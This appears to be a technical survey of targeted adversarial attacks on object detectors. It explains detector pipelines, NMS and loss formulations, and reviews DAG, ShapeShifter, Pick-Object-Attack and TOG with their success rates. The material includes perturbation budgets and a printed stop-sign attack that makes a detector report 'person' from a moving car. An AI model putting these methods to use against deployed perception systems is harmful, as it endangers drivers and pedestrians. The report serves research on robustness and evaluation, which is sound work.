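# Targeted Attacks That Force Object Detectors to Output Chosen Labels and Bounding Boxes

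## What an object detector outputs and what an attacker can choose

An object detector is a model that finds the objects in an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Four numbers define each box's position and size. For a street scene, the list might contain a person at 0.98, a bicycle at 0.91 and a stop sign at 0.87. Self-driving cars use these lists to read traffic signs, and surveillance systems use them to detect intruders.

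In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, yet an image classifier labelled every altered example printed in the paper an ostrich. Such alterations, called perturbations, also work on object detectors. An untargeted attack succeeds if the detector makes any error, while a targeted attack must produce the output the attacker specified, such as the label "umbrella" on a stop sign or a pedestrian's box on an empty stretch of road. Any perturbation that produces a chosen wrong output also produces an error, so the smallest change that works for a targeted attack is at least as large as the smallest that works for an untargeted one. The size of the difference depends largely on how the detector produces its list of labels and boxes.

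### From pixels to a short list

A detector scores many candidate boxes across the whole image, then discards nearly all of them. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes each candidate in the detector YOLOv3 by its centre coordinates, width, height, objectness score and class probabilities. Objectness is the model's estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object, and the class probabilities estimate how likely that object is to belong to each class. A candidate's confidence is its objectness multiplied by its highest class probability, so a box with objectness 0.9 and a highest class probability of 0.8, for "dog", has a confidence of 0.72.

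The detector then discards candidates below a confidence threshold. The remaining candidates usually include several boxes around each object, because neighbouring candidates respond to the same pixels. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats the process with the most confident box still left.

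The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose two squares have sides of 100 pixels and one is shifted 50 pixels to the right of the other. They share 50 × 100 = 5,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000, so their IoU is one third, although half of each square lies inside the other. If the second square also moves 50 pixels down, the IoU falls to 2,500/17,500, or one seventh. A common threshold for counting a box as correct is an IoU of 0.5, which a square of this size still meets when shifted sideways by up to 33 pixels.

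NMS makes an attack harder because it hides spare candidates. If a perturbation relabels only the box that NMS keeps, or pushes that box's score below the threshold, a neighbour that NMS would have deleted can take its place with the original label. The attack therefore also has to change candidates that never appear in the clean output.

### Three families of detector

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the two-stage detector that many attack papers use. Its first stage places nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes at each position on a grid of image features. A 1,000 × 600 pixel image has about 20,000 anchors. The network gives each one an objectness score and adjusts its coordinates, then NMS at an IoU of 0.7 reduces them to about 2,000 proposals. Up to 300 of the highest-scoring proposals go to the second stage, which classifies and refines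 them. An attacker has to influence both stages, because a region that never becomes a proposal never receives a label. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which two-stage detectors were harder to attack than one-stage ones. It attributes this partly to each feature in Faster R-CNN depending on a smaller area of the image, which limits the reach of a local perturbation.

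One-stage detectors skip the proposal step. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) presented the first YOLO model, which divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all, in a single pass. Each box's confidence score combines the probability that it contains an object with the predicted IoU between that box and the true one. Each cell has one set of class probabilities, so two boxes from the same cell cannot carry different labels.

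SSD, another one-stage design, works with many more candidates, 8,732 for an image of 300 × 300 pixels. It has no separate objectness score; "background" is one more class that competes with the others for each box. According to *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015), the detector drops candidates with a confidence below 0.01, applies NMS within each class at an IoU of 0.45, and keeps the top 200. Because NMS runs separately for each class, a box labelled "umbrella" does not delete an overlapping box labelled "stop sign". An attack that raises the new label's score without lowering the old one's can therefore leave both boxes in the output.

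The third family uses transformers, networks in which each element of a set can draw on all the others. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first of these detectors, DETR. It has 100 output slots per image, each of which holds either a labelled box or "no object". Most slots stay empty, since images in COCO, a standard benchmark, contain seven objects on average. During training, an algorithm pairs every true object with exactly one slot, and the model learns to leave the rest empty. The slots also exchange information, so one can suppress a duplicate in another. DETR thus predicts the set of objects directly and needs no NMS. When Carion and colleagues applied NMS anyway, it improved accuracy after the first layer of the decoder, the part of the network that fills the slots, but slightly lowered it after the last layers because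 it deleted correct boxes. An attacker on DETR doesn't have to get past NMS, but a perturbation aimed at one slot may disturb the others.

### The attacker's problem and its usual substitute

Szegedy and colleagues stated the problem for classifiers: given an image and a target label, find the smallest perturbation for which the classifier returns that label, with every pixel value still in its valid range. Chow and colleagues carried it over to detectors:

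$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{O}(x') = O^*, \;\; \hat{O}(x') \neq \hat{O}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $\hat{O}$ the detector's final list and $O^*$ the list the attacker wants. The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the change. The $L_0$ norm counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value.

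Even for one label, Szegedy and colleagues considered the exact problem too hard, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the model's loss on the target label. This would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it generally is not. Detectors are harder still because the threshold and NMS either keep a box or discard it. A tiny change to the pixels therefore usually leaves the same boxes on the list, which doesn't show which changes would bring the output closer to the target. Box coordinates are also continuous, so an attack cannot realistically match a chosen list exactly. In practice, each box has to be close enough to its target, again measured by IoU.

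The usual substitute fixes the allowed size of the perturbation in advance and searches inside that limit. The attacker writes a loss that is low when the candidates, before any filtering, agree with the chosen output; often it is the detector's own training loss, computed against a false list. The attack then lowers the loss in repeated steps:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[\, x'_t - \alpha \,\text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{x'_t} \mathcal{L}(x'_t;\, O^*)\right) \right]$$

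The gradient $\nabla$ shows, for every pixel value, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function discards the magnitudes, so each value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$ in the direction that helps the attack. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. Unlike training, which updates the detector's weights, this procedure keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

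Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied projected gradient descent on image classifiers. Their version is untargeted because it adds the gradient step to increase the loss of the true label. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, found that the final losses were close together, and conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence comes from classifiers of small images and may not carry over to a goal as specific as a full list of boxes. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that a strong attack may require thousands of iterations, so the failure of a ten-step attack is weak evidence that no suitable perturbation exists.

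The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and papers give it on one of two scales. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many networks take values from 0 to 1, so the conversion factor is 255. Chow and colleagues used a budget of 0.031, a step of 0.008 and ten iterations. On the 0 to 255 scale, the budget is 0.031 × 255 ≈ 7.9 and the step is about 2. A pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit at the fourth. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a more recent study of attacks on detectors, gives a budget of the same size as 8. Each value changes only slightly, but an attack can change all 270,000 values in a 300 × 300 colour image at once.

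The gradient step requires access to the model's internals, which makes the attack white-box. A black-box attacker lacks this access but may be able to send images to the model and read the boxes and scores it returns, or may compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Nguyen and colleagues add a grey-box category for partial knowledge. Earlier, Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between networks that read handwritten digits and found that perturbations made for one network caused errors in another at rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Those rates count any wrong digit, which is a looser criterion than the transfer of one chosen wrong answer.

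### What there is to choose

A detector's output offers more to choose from than a classifier's single label.

| Choice | Part of the output | What the perturbation has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Class scores | The chosen class beats the true one on every candidate that could survive |
| Existence | Objectness, or the background class | Candidates fall below the threshold, or rise above it where nothing is present |
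| Position | Centre coordinates | The surviving box moves to the chosen place |
| Size | Width and height | The surviving box grows or shrinks as planned |
| Number of objects | All candidates together | The right number of boxes passes both the threshold and NMS |

Attacks are named after what the attacker chooses to change in the detector's output. Mislabelling makes the detector give an object the wrong label, fabrication makes it report an object that isn't in the image, and vanishing makes it miss an object. An attack plan is the full list of labels, and boxes where needed, that the attacker wants the detector to output for an image.

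The attacker's choices interfere with one another. Suppose a person and a bicycle overlap with an IoU of 0.6 and an attacker wants SSD to label both "dog". If the attack changes both labels, NMS treats the boxes as duplicates and deletes the less confident one, leaving one dog detection instead of two. In detectors with anchors, moving or resizing a box requires changing outputs that are expressed relative to its anchor. In Faster R-CNN, the horizontal output is the box's shift from the anchor divided by the anchor's width, and the width output is the natural logarithm of the box's width divided by the anchor's width. For an anchor 128 pixels wide, moving the box 50 pixels horizontally requires changing the first output by about 0.39, and doubling its width requires changing the second by about 0.69. To place a box far from any existing detection, it is usually simpler to raise the score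 of a candidate already there than to move one across the image.

Papers disagree on which attacks count as targeted, and vanishing is a borderline case. Chow and colleagues call it targeted, with an empty list of detections as the target. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), a later paper on the same attacks, and *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) also call it targeted. Nguyen and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that imposes a class label of the attacker's choice, so they can include vanishing only by treating "background" as that label. They split fabrication attacks between the two categories, listing the version by Chow and colleagues as targeted and Daedalus, another attack that floods the output with false boxes, as untargeted. An attacker who makes objects vanish does choose an outcome, but the detector does not have to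 report anything in particular. This report therefore refers to vanishing by name and, unless noted otherwise, uses "targeted" for attacks in which the attacker specifies something the detector must report.

### Why mAP cannot show targeted success

Developers compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A reported box counts as correct if its label matches a true object and its IoU with that object reaches a threshold. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects the detector found. Plotting precision against recall as the confidence threshold varies gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision for one class. The mAP is the mean of these areas over all classes. *DETOUR* (2026) reports it at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (mAP@50) and over the range from 0.5 to 0.95 (mAP@50:95). Nguyen and colleagues use the term mAP only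 for an average over several IoU thresholds, so two papers' figures are not always comparable.

All of these versions compare the detector's list with the truth, without using the attacker's list. If a stop sign comes back as an umbrella, as a dog or not at all, the class "stop sign" loses the same correct detection. Chow and colleagues tested a YOLOv3 detector on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes. Its mAP was 83.43% on clean images. It fell to 0.31% under an attack meant to make all detections vanish, to 1.41% under one meant to produce many false boxes, and to 1.73% under one meant to give each object its least likely label. These figures alone don't show which attack produced which score, or whether any object received the label chosen for it.

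The score can also mislead about how much damage a user would see. The standard protocol counts boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001, but the usual setting for YOLO detectors hides everything below 0.25. *Fluently Lying* finds that accuracy and the number of detections normally fall together, but in one case, at a budget of 8, the share of accuracy lost was 63 percentage points larger than the share of detections removed, so the detector still reported many boxes that were no longer right. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) surveys eight methods for adversarial patches, which confine the change to one visible region, and finds that all eight report mAP but only three also report a success rate. It argues that mAP exaggerates the effect of a patch because harmless stray boxes still lower the score.

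Separate error rates distinguish vanished objects from fabricated ones, but they do not show which label appeared. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which uses radar images, notes that a fall in mAP combines the effects of vanished objects, false alarms and displaced boxes. It also reports the share of objects missed (41% under its attack) and the number of false alarms per image (about one).

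An attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the stated goal, so the goal has to be stated precisely. Nguyen and colleagues note that success needs a definition, and cite work on vanishing attacks that counts an image as a success only if every box in it disappears. For mislabelling, the definition has to specify whether the chosen label must appear or any wrong label will do, and at what confidence. It also needs an IoU threshold, because a correct label on a box in the wrong place may not be what the attacker wanted. Finally, it has to cover the original label, which can survive next to the new one. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) counts an attack that alters a product's label as successful only if the original object disappears and the target class appears. The study also checks the shape of the false box, reasoning that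 an absurdly small one would probably trip an anomaly detector.

An attack's success rate can be counted per object or per image. *BadDet+* (2026), a study of backdoors, which an attacker plants during training, creates a separate test image for each object so that only one is under attack at a time. This gives a clean rate per object but does not test whether an attacker could control every object in an image at once. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of objects and its failures are independent. In an image with seven objects, the COCO average, it would succeed on all seven only 48% of the time, so the same attack could accurately be reported as 90% or 48% successful.

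## Assigning wrong labels to candidate boxes: Dense Adversary Generation and Pick-Object-Attack

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presented Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which works on Faster R-CNN and on networks for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. Xie and colleagues believed theirs was the first systematic study of such attacks on a large dataset. They treated detection and segmentation as many classification problems within one image, since detection classifies each candidate box and segmentation classifies each pixel. An attacker can therefore assign a wrong label to every box or pixel and change all the scores at once to favour those labels.

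### The loss and the active set

DAG takes a set of candidates $t_1, \dots, t_N$ with true classes $l_1, \dots, l_N$ and assigns each a wrong class $l'_n$. Its loss is the true class's score minus the assigned class's score, summed over the candidates:

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ f_{l_n}(X + r,\, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X + r,\, t_n) \right]$$

Here $X$ is the image, $r$ is the perturbation, and $f_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss falls when the true class's score falls or the assigned class's score rises.

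DAG picks the wrong labels by drawing a random permutation of the classes for each image, with no class mapped to itself. In a photograph of two dogs and a car, every candidate box on either dog might get "train" and every candidate box on the car "sheep". Xie and colleagues count background as a class, so the permutation as they define it can assign "background" to an object, in which case the attack tries to make the detector miss that object.

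At each iteration, DAG classifies all the candidates and keeps those still assigned to their true class as the active set. It adds up the gradients for the active candidates only, divides the sum by its largest absolute entry and multiplies it by 0.5. The pixel value that changes most moves by half a level on the 0 to 255 scale, and the others move in proportion to their gradients. The attack stops when the active set is empty or after 150 iterations. It sets no separate limit on the total perturbation, so a pixel value that moved by half a level in the same direction at all 150 iterations would change by 75 levels.

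The active set saves computation because few candidates remain in it after the early iterations, but it also weakens the attacker's control over the labels. Suppose a candidate on a dog scores 9 for "dog", 7 for "cow" and 2 for "train", and the permutation has assigned it "train". A few steps might change these scores to 6.5, 6.8 and 4.5. The loss for this candidate has fallen from 7 to 2, but "cow" now has the highest score, so the candidate leaves the active set with a label the attacker did not choose. It returns only if "dog" regains the highest score. An empty active set therefore shows only that no target's true class has the highest score, although Xie and colleagues describe all targets as "predicted as desired" at that point.

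### Candidates that were never attacked

DAG computes its perturbation for the candidates that Faster R-CNN proposes on the original image. The perturbation changes the features that the first stage uses to propose candidates, so the altered image yields different ones. Xie and colleagues found that the detector might still classify these new candidates correctly. An attack can therefore cause the detector to misclassify every candidate it targeted and still leave the final output largely intact.

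Xie and colleagues addressed this by attacking many more candidates. While computing the perturbation, they raised the NMS threshold in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. The higher threshold keeps boxes that lie closer together. Two squares with sides of 100 pixels, for example, can both be kept if one is shifted sideways by about 5 pixels, instead of about 18. A new candidate on the altered image will probably fall close to one that the attack has already fooled, and they expected the error to carry over to it. They then kept only the proposals that overlapped a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and gave its class a confidence above 0.1.

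Experiments with thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 supported the idea, as the detector's mAP on the altered images fell when the threshold rose. Higher thresholds also slowed convergence, because a single perturbation had to fool more candidates.

Even 3,000 proposals are a tiny sample of the possible boxes in an image. Two opposite corners define a box, so an image with $K$ pixels has on the order of $K^2$ boxes. A 300 × 300 image has 90,000 pixels but about 2 billion boxes with edges on whole pixels. Xie and colleagues used this argument to explain why detectors should be harder to attack than segmentation networks.

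The number of possible boxes explains well why an attack cannot list them all in advance. It is a less convincing measure of how much work DAG has to do, because the detector scores only a small fraction of those boxes. The plots of DAG's progress go up to 40,000 active pixels for segmentation but only 500 active boxes for detection. DAG averaged 47 and 41 iterations on two detectors and 32 and 54 on two segmentation networks, so neither task consistently took more iterations.

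Later attacks handled the shifting candidates differently. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) attacks the proposal stage. Its loss lowers the objectness of every proposal that overlaps an object and pulls the proposal's predicted shifts in position and size towards 100,000, an absurdly large value. On 3,000 COCO images, this reduced the mAP of one Faster R-CNN from 59.2% to 5.1% at an IoU of 0.5. If no usable proposal covers an object, it no longer matters which candidates appear, but the attacker can't choose the label. An attack that needs a particular label can instead recompute the candidates at every iteration and target those the current image produces, as ShapeShifter and Pick-Object-Attack, described below, both do.

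### What the DAG experiments measured

Xie and colleagues tested DAG on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, each built on either ZFNet or the larger VGG-16 image network and trained on one or two years of PASCAL VOC data. As a control, they randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps the size of the change but destroys its pattern.

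| Detector | mAP, clean images | mAP under DAG | mAP, shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, 2007 data | 58.70% | 3.61% | 58.33% |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 data | 61.07% | 1.95% | 60.94% |
| VGG-16, 2007 data | 69.14% | 5.92% | 68.68% |
| VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 data | 72.07% | 3.36% | 71.97% |

The shuffled perturbations lowered the detectors' mAP by less than half a percentage point, so the damage comes from how the changes are arranged, not their size. More training data didn't protect the detectors, since both of those trained on two years of data ended with a lower mAP than their counterparts. Under 1% of images still had active candidates when the attack reached its iteration limit.

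The changes were small on average. Xie and colleagues measured a root mean square change per pixel, taking its three colour values together, of 0.0015 to 0.0027 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 0.4 to 0.7 levels out of 255. But the changes vary widely between images. Wei, Liang and colleagues ran DAG on their own Faster R-CNN in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) and showed four examples. A picture of a cat needed one iteration and looked unchanged, while one of a motorbike needed 81 and had perturbations they called "very obvious". Another picture took 133. DAG does not limit the size of the changes, so its high success rate is partly a result of allowing larger ones on difficult images.

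Two independent tests reproduced the drop in Faster R-CNN's accuracy under DAG. Wei and colleagues measured a drop in mAP from 0.70 to 0.05, with the attack taking 9.3 seconds per image. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* reports a drop from 67.37% to 3.56%, at 8 seconds per image, with no pixel changed by more than about 6 intensity levels.

None of these experiments shows whether the attack makes the detector report the assigned labels. Xie and colleagues drew the labels at random and measured success by mAP, which does not distinguish one wrong label from another.

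Xie and colleagues write that Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) can control the output "very well". Their evidence is two segmentation examples in which the network labels chosen regions of an image as "airplane" and "bus". These examples show that an attack can assign chosen labels to pixels, which have fixed positions. Candidate boxes shift when the image changes, and Xie and colleagues do not report how often an object in a detector's final list carried its assigned label.

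This gap explains why the literature classifies the attack in two ways. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, calls DAG targeted because it needs a specific wrong label for every candidate. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* calls it untargeted because the labels are random and any misclassification counts as a success. The loss is targeted, but the stopping rule and the evaluation are not. Since a targeted attack has to be judged by its output, "untargeted" better describes what Xie and colleagues demonstrated.

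*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* uses a suitable test for its own mislabelling attacks. It counts an attack on an object as successful if the altered image has a box with the target label that sufficiently overlaps the object's original box. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, uses almost the same rule. Neither test requires the old label to disappear. *BadDet+* criticises the same omission in studies of backdoors.

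The transfer results have the same limitation. They show that errors transfer between similar networks, but not whether an assigned label would. Perturbations computed on the ZFNet detector trained on 2007 data reduced the mAP of a ZFNet detector trained on more data from 61.07% to 22.15%, but they reduced the mAP of the VGG-16 detector only from 69.14% to 66.01%. Wei and colleagues found a similarly small drop on SSD, from 0.68 to 0.64. Adding perturbations from several networks together worked better, and the sum of four, two from detectors and two from segmentation networks, reduced the mAP of an unseen detector from 80.20% to 64.52%.

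### ShapeShifter: a chosen label on a stop sign

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) measured how often a detector reported the chosen label, but only for stop signs and with clearly visible changes. They altered the red area of a stop sign so that Faster R-CNN would report a person or a sports ball, then printed the result and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. An attempt counted as a success only if the target class had the highest confidence of all detections, and at least 30%. The "person" sign succeeded in 87% of the photographs and the "sports ball" sign in 40%. Fainter versions succeeded in only 13% and 27%, respectively.

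At each optimisation step, Chen and colleagues ran the proposal stage on the current image and held the resulting candidates fixed while they computed the gradient, which avoided differentiating through NMS. They then filmed the more conspicuous signs from a moving car. The detector reported the true label, stop sign, in only one of 405 frames, but it reported the chosen label, person, in just 190. It detected nothing there in the other 214.

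### Pick-Object-Attack: relabelling one type of object

In *Pick-Object-Attack*, Mohamad Nezami, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) extended chosen-label attacks to arbitrary objects, using small changes to the image. Unlike DAG, their attack must also leave the rest of the detector's output unchanged. In one example, "sign" becomes "flowers" while the other labels in the scene stay the same. They attacked a Faster R-CNN trained on Visual Genome, a dataset with 1,600 object classes, many of which are close in meaning or describe parts of other objects.

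The attacker picks an object type that the detector has found in the image, such as "sign", and a target class $k$. The attack first builds a mask that covers every box labelled "sign" on the original image. The mask stays fixed, and the attack changes only pixels inside it. At each iteration, it runs the detector again, collects the set $a$ of boxes that currently carry the old label, and lowers the loss

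$$L = -\sum_{i \in a} \log g_{i,k}$$

where $g_{i,k}$ is the probability that the detector gives to class $k$ for box $i$. The logarithm makes the loss large when this probability is close to zero, so boxes far from the target label pull hardest. Because the class probabilities of a box add up to 1, raising the target also takes probability away from the other classes, and the loss needs no separate term for the old label.

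As in DAG, a box leaves the set as soon as it loses the old label, but here the attack can continue after the set is empty. Once no box is labelled "sign", the attack picks the box with the highest probability for the target class from all boxes that overlap the mask. If that box already has the target label, the attack has succeeded. If not, it keeps pushing that box towards the target, for up to 60 iterations in total.

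The attack therefore succeeds if no box has the old label and at least one has the new one. This is stricter than DAG's rule, which doesn't require the chosen label to appear, and stricter than tests that allow the old label to remain. But not every box needs the new label. If an image has five boxes for birds and the target is "sign", the attack can succeed with one "sign" box and four that have other labels or have disappeared.

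### How often the chosen label appeared

Mohamad Nezami and colleagues tested each version of the attack on 1,000 images with ten randomly chosen target classes per image, or 10,000 targeted attempts. One version attacks the object type with the most boxes in the image, and the other attacks the type the detector is most confident about. For comparison, they also ran untargeted versions, which only have to remove the old label, and a DAG-based attack on all objects at once.

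| Attack | Success rate | mAP of the other objects | Mean size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen label, most frequent type | 89.90% | 86.09% | 0.00118 |
| Chosen label, most confident type | 76.97% | 91.97% | 0.00114 |
| Any other label, most frequent type | 95.30% | 94.20% | 0.00049 |
| Any other label, most confident type | 98.40% | 95.47% | 0.00041 |
| All objects, based on DAG | 79.80% | 0.30% (all objects) | 0.00139 |

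The size of the change is its Euclidean length divided by the size of the image. Obtaining a chosen label took a change 2.4 times as large as removing the old label for the most frequent type, and 2.8 times as large for the most confident type. Obtaining a chosen label also had lower success rates, by 5 and 21 percentage points respectively.

Of the 2,303 failures on the most confident type, 1,750 occurred because the altered image had no box left that overlapped the mask. Where a box remained, the success rate was 93.3%. The main difficulty was therefore keeping a box in the right place while changing its class. This problem does not arise for image classifiers, which always return some label. The loss contributes to these failures because it rewards the target class only on boxes that exist and has no term that keeps a box in the output.

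Black-box attacks, which can only query the detector, also remove detections more often than they change labels. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) tested five methods under a tight limit on the Euclidean size of the change to the image. The highest success rate was 0.6% for changing a label and 4.4% for removing a detection. Both rates are far below those of Pick-Object-Attack, which has access to the detector's gradients and sets no fixed limit on the change.

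Pick-Object-Attack often produced the target label with low confidence. Boxes with that label had an average confidence of 26.6% for the most frequent type and 24.5% for the most confident type. Mohamad Nezami and colleagues regard these values as high, and when probability is divided among 1,600 classes, the top class can have much less than half. But many applications would hide such boxes. A box with average confidence would fall below the 30% threshold that Chen and colleagues used for stop signs, so it would not count as a detection.

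Mohamad Nezami and colleagues also conclude that the most confident object is harder to attack than the most frequent one, because the change relative to the area of the mask was about seven times as large. This measure exaggerates the difference because the masks for the most confident object were smaller. It divides the Euclidean length of the change by the number of pixels in the mask. If every pixel changes by the same amount, the length grows only with the square root of that number, so a mask a quarter of the size doubles the result. Measured by the number of iterations, the most frequent object was harder to attack.

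### Leaving the other objects unchanged

Pick-Object-Attack protects the other objects only through the mask, since its loss has no term for them. To measure the side effects, Mohamad Nezami and colleagues treated the detector's output on the original image as ground truth and computed the mAP of the objects outside the mask. With a chosen label, this mAP was 86% or 92%, so part of the output changed even where no pixel did. One reason is that the altered region produces new proposals. Larger masks and larger changes both did more damage, so targeting a specific label makes it harder to leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

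These figures leave out the objects most at risk, those that overlap the target. If the attacker relabels a bicycle, the mask also covers part of its rider, and a measurement restricted to objects outside the mask may not count the rider. A full test would compare, before and after the attack, every detection except the chosen ones.

The side effects matter because other software may use the detector's output. Mohamad Nezami and colleagues fed the detections into an image captioning system and compared the captions before and after each attack using BLEU-1, which scores single-word overlap from 0 to 100. The score was 45 and 58 for the two targeted versions, 63 and 70 for the untargeted ones, and 23 for the attack on all objects. After that last attack, a caption about two teddy bears on a bed became one about a blender in the water, which a user would notice even if the picture looked normal.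 A targeted attack that changed "sheep" to "cat" produced a believable caption about a cat lying in the grass. However, controlling the label did not guarantee control over the caption. When "bird" became "sign", the caption mentioned a skateboard, a word the system's language model favoured in that sentence.

The attack in the last row of the table is a simplified relative of DAG, which a different version of the paper calls "Non-Tar-All". It gives every box in the image the same wrong label, whereas DAG permutes the classes, and it keeps attacking all boxes, whereas DAG drops those it has already fooled. It also has to remove every original class from the image within 120 iterations, which is much harder than removing one class. Its 79.8% success rate therefore does not measure DAG's performance, and the higher rates of Pick-Object-Attack do not show that its optimisation method is better.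 The comparison does show how much less an attacker disturbs the image and the captions by attacking a single type of object.

Targeted attacks also survived enlargement of the altered images better than untargeted ones. After the images were enlarged by 40%, targeted attacks still succeeded in 78% and 74% of cases, compared with 35% and 52% for untargeted attacks. Shrinking the images to 60% of their original size reduced the targeted success rates to 17% and 11%. Mohamad Nezami and colleagues attribute the targeted attacks' greater durability to their larger perturbations. The untargeted attack stops as soon as the old label is gone, often by a small margin, so slightly blurring the perturbation can bring the label back.

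Mohamad Nezami and colleagues say that their approach extends easily to several objects but that a targeted attack on all objects is "not feasible", though they report no experiment to support the second claim. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, published the same year, describes attacks that attempt this on detectors of any family by computing the detector's own training loss against a complete false list of objects.

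## Specifying the whole list of detections: the TOG attacks

TOG (targeted adversarial objectness gradient) computes the detector's own training loss against a false list of boxes and labels. Chow and colleagues describe it as training in reverse, since it keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. DAG and Pick-Object-Attack work only on class scores, but TOG's loss also covers the existence, position and size of every box.

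### The training loss, term by term

Chow and colleagues write out the loss for YOLOv3. Training first makes one candidate responsible for each object on the target list, based on the object's centre and its overlap with the anchors. In the formulas below, $\mathbb{1}_i$ is 1 if candidate $i$ is responsible for an object and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{C}_i$ is the candidate's objectness.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}_i \left(-\ln \hat{C}_i\right) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}} = \sum_i (1-\mathbb{1}_i)\left(-\ln(1-\hat{C}_i)\right)$$

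The objectness term is large when a responsible candidate has a low objectness score, and the no-object term is large when any other candidate has a high score.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}_i \left[ (b^x_i-\hat{b}^x_i)^2 + (b^y_i-\hat{b}^y_i)^2 + \left(\sqrt{b^W_i}-\sqrt{\hat{b}^W_i}\right)^2 + \left(\sqrt{b^H_i}-\sqrt{\hat{b}^H_i}\right)^2 \right]$$

The location term compares the target's centre, width and height with the candidate's, which are marked with a hat. The square roots make an error of a given size count more for a small box than for a large one.

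$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}_i \sum_{c} \ell(p^c_i, \hat{p}^c_i)$$

The class term covers every class $c$ separately. Here $\ell$ is the binary cross-entropy, which equals $-\ln \hat{p}$ for the target class and $-\ln(1-\hat{p})$ for every other class. The full loss adds the four terms, two of them with weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} + \lambda_{\text{noobj}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}} + \lambda_{\text{loc}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}}$$

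The no-object term needs a weight because it covers so many candidates. For a 416 × 416 image, YOLOv3 uses grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells with three candidates per cell (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, *Adversarial Detection*, 2022), which makes 10,647 candidates. If the image contains one object and every other candidate has an objectness of only 0.001, the unweighted no-object term is still about 10.6.

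### One candidate in numbers

Suppose the candidate responsible for a dog has an objectness of 0.9 and class probabilities of 0.8 for "dog", 0.1 for "cat", and close to zero for all other classes. The attacker wants to change the label to "cat" while keeping the same box.

| Loss term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | −ln 0.9 | 0.105 |
| No-object | does not apply to a responsible candidate | 0 |
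| Location | target box equals current box | 0 |
| Class: "cat" should be 1 | −ln 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Class: "dog" should be 0 | −ln (1 − 0.8) | 1.609 |
| Total | | 4.017 |

If the list contained the correct label, the same candidate would have a loss of 0.43. Nearly all of the increase comes from the class term, so the first steps of the attack mainly change the label.

YOLO models measure the position of a box's centre within its grid cell, so 0.5 is the middle of the cell. If the attacker also wants to shift the centre horizontally from 0.5 to 0.8, the location term becomes (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, or about 2% of the new total. It would need a weight of about 43 to match the class term of 3.91. Redmon and colleagues used a location weight of 5 to train the first YOLO model, which would raise the term here to 0.45.

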